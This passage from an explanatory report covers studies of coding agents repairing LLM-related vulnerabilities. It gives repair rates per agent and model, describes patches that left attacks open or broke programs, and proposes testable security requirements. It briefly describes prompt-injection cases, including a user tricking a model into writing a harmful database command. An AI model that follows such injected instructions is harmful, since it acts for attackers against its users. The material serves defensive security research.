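Researchers have studied attacks on agents much more than defenses. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) counted 3.9 papers on attacks for each one on defenses among 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. If coding agents could write reliable repairs, maintainers might be able to keep up with the growing number of vulnerability reports.

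Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tested five coding agents, each with two OpenAI models. They started with 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI software and kept the 205 in which a language model was the entry point, a link in the attack chain or the target. They could reproduce 101 of these in a working copy of the software. Each agent received the code and a description of the vulnerability and submitted one patch.

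Blocking a known attack was not enough for a patch to pass, because the patch could leave other versions of the attack open or stop them all by breaking the program. Five researchers therefore read every patch.

| Agent | Repaired with GPT-4o | Repaired with GPT-5.2-Codex | Prompt-injection flaws repaired with GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 9 of 101 | 54 of 101 | 8 of 28 |
| SWE-agent | 22 of 101 | 49 of 101 | 8 of 28 |
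| Aider | 20 of 101 | 39 of 101 | 5 of 28 |
| AutoCodeRover | 9 of 71 | 26 of 71 | 5 of 22 |
| Agentless | 11 of 71 | 25 of 71 | 6 of 22 |

The last two agents work only on Python projects, so they attempted fewer repairs. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex had the best result, repairing 53.47%. With GPT-4o, the same agent repaired only 8.91%.

Some of this improvement may have come from differences in training data. GPT-4o's ended in October 2023, before the vulnerabilities became public, while Ma and colleagues do not rule out that GPT-5.2-Codex's included some of the official patches. But OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5.2-Codex, so 53.47% probably underestimates what agents can do now.

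Ma and colleagues conclude that flaws involving a language model are harder to repair than traditional ones. In their data, OpenHands repaired 29% of the prompt-injection flaws and 63% of the others. This is a better comparison than the one they make with OpenHands' 71.8% score on SWE-bench Verified, because that test consists of general programming problems, not vulnerabilities.

Of the 626 failed attempts, 119 produced no usable patch. The other 507 produced patches that the reviewers rejected, and in more than 70% of these the patch either left a way to attack or damaged the program. Two examples involve model-written code:

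- In an add-on for LlamaIndex, a user could trick the model into writing a harmful database command. The agent's patch passed the command through a standard database function that did nothing to check or restrict it, so the attack still worked.
- Vanna, a library for analyzing data, runs Python code that a model writes to draw charts. The agent's patch stopped the attack by forbidding so many parts of Python that the library could no longer draw normal charts.

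Human developers in Shen and colleagues' sample had the same difficulty, because a repair to such a tool has to separate harmful code from useful code. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex took under four minutes and $0.44 per attempt on average. Reviewers spent about 500 hours checking just over 1,000 patches, or nearly half an hour each. Unless maintainers can automate much of that checking, agents will save them less work than the low price per attempt suggests.

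### Requirements that a developer can test

Shen and colleagues want governments and industry groups to write security standards for common uses of agents. These standards would be most useful if their requirements were testable. A developer can check in minutes whether a new installation accepts connections from other machines, whereas a requirement to "use secure defaults" leaves each developer to decide what counts as secure. The table gives one possible requirement for each main type of framework flaw.

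| Type of flaw | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated endpoints | Every endpoint refuses unknown callers, except those on a short published list | Call each endpoint without a credential |
| Unsafe defaults | A new installation accepts connections only from its own machine | Install the program, change nothing and try to connect from another machine |
| Mishandled credentials | Secrets do not appear in logs or in the model's context | Run the agent with marked fake keys and search for them afterwards |
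| Weak isolation | Sandboxed code cannot reach files outside its folder | Place a marked file outside the sandbox and try to read it from inside |

Chen and colleagues used marked fake credentials in this way to find skills that leak credentials. A project can run all four tests automatically before each release. This would also catch old flaws that return, such as OpenClaw matching senders by display name.

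An endpoint can pass these tests by refusing unknown callers and still give known callers too much authority, and no fixed test covers every way out of a sandbox. A test can also require the wrong behavior, as OpenClaw's did when it checked that the Telegram adapter accepted senders by username. Each security test also needs a matching test of normal use. Without one, a patch like the one for Vanna would pass.
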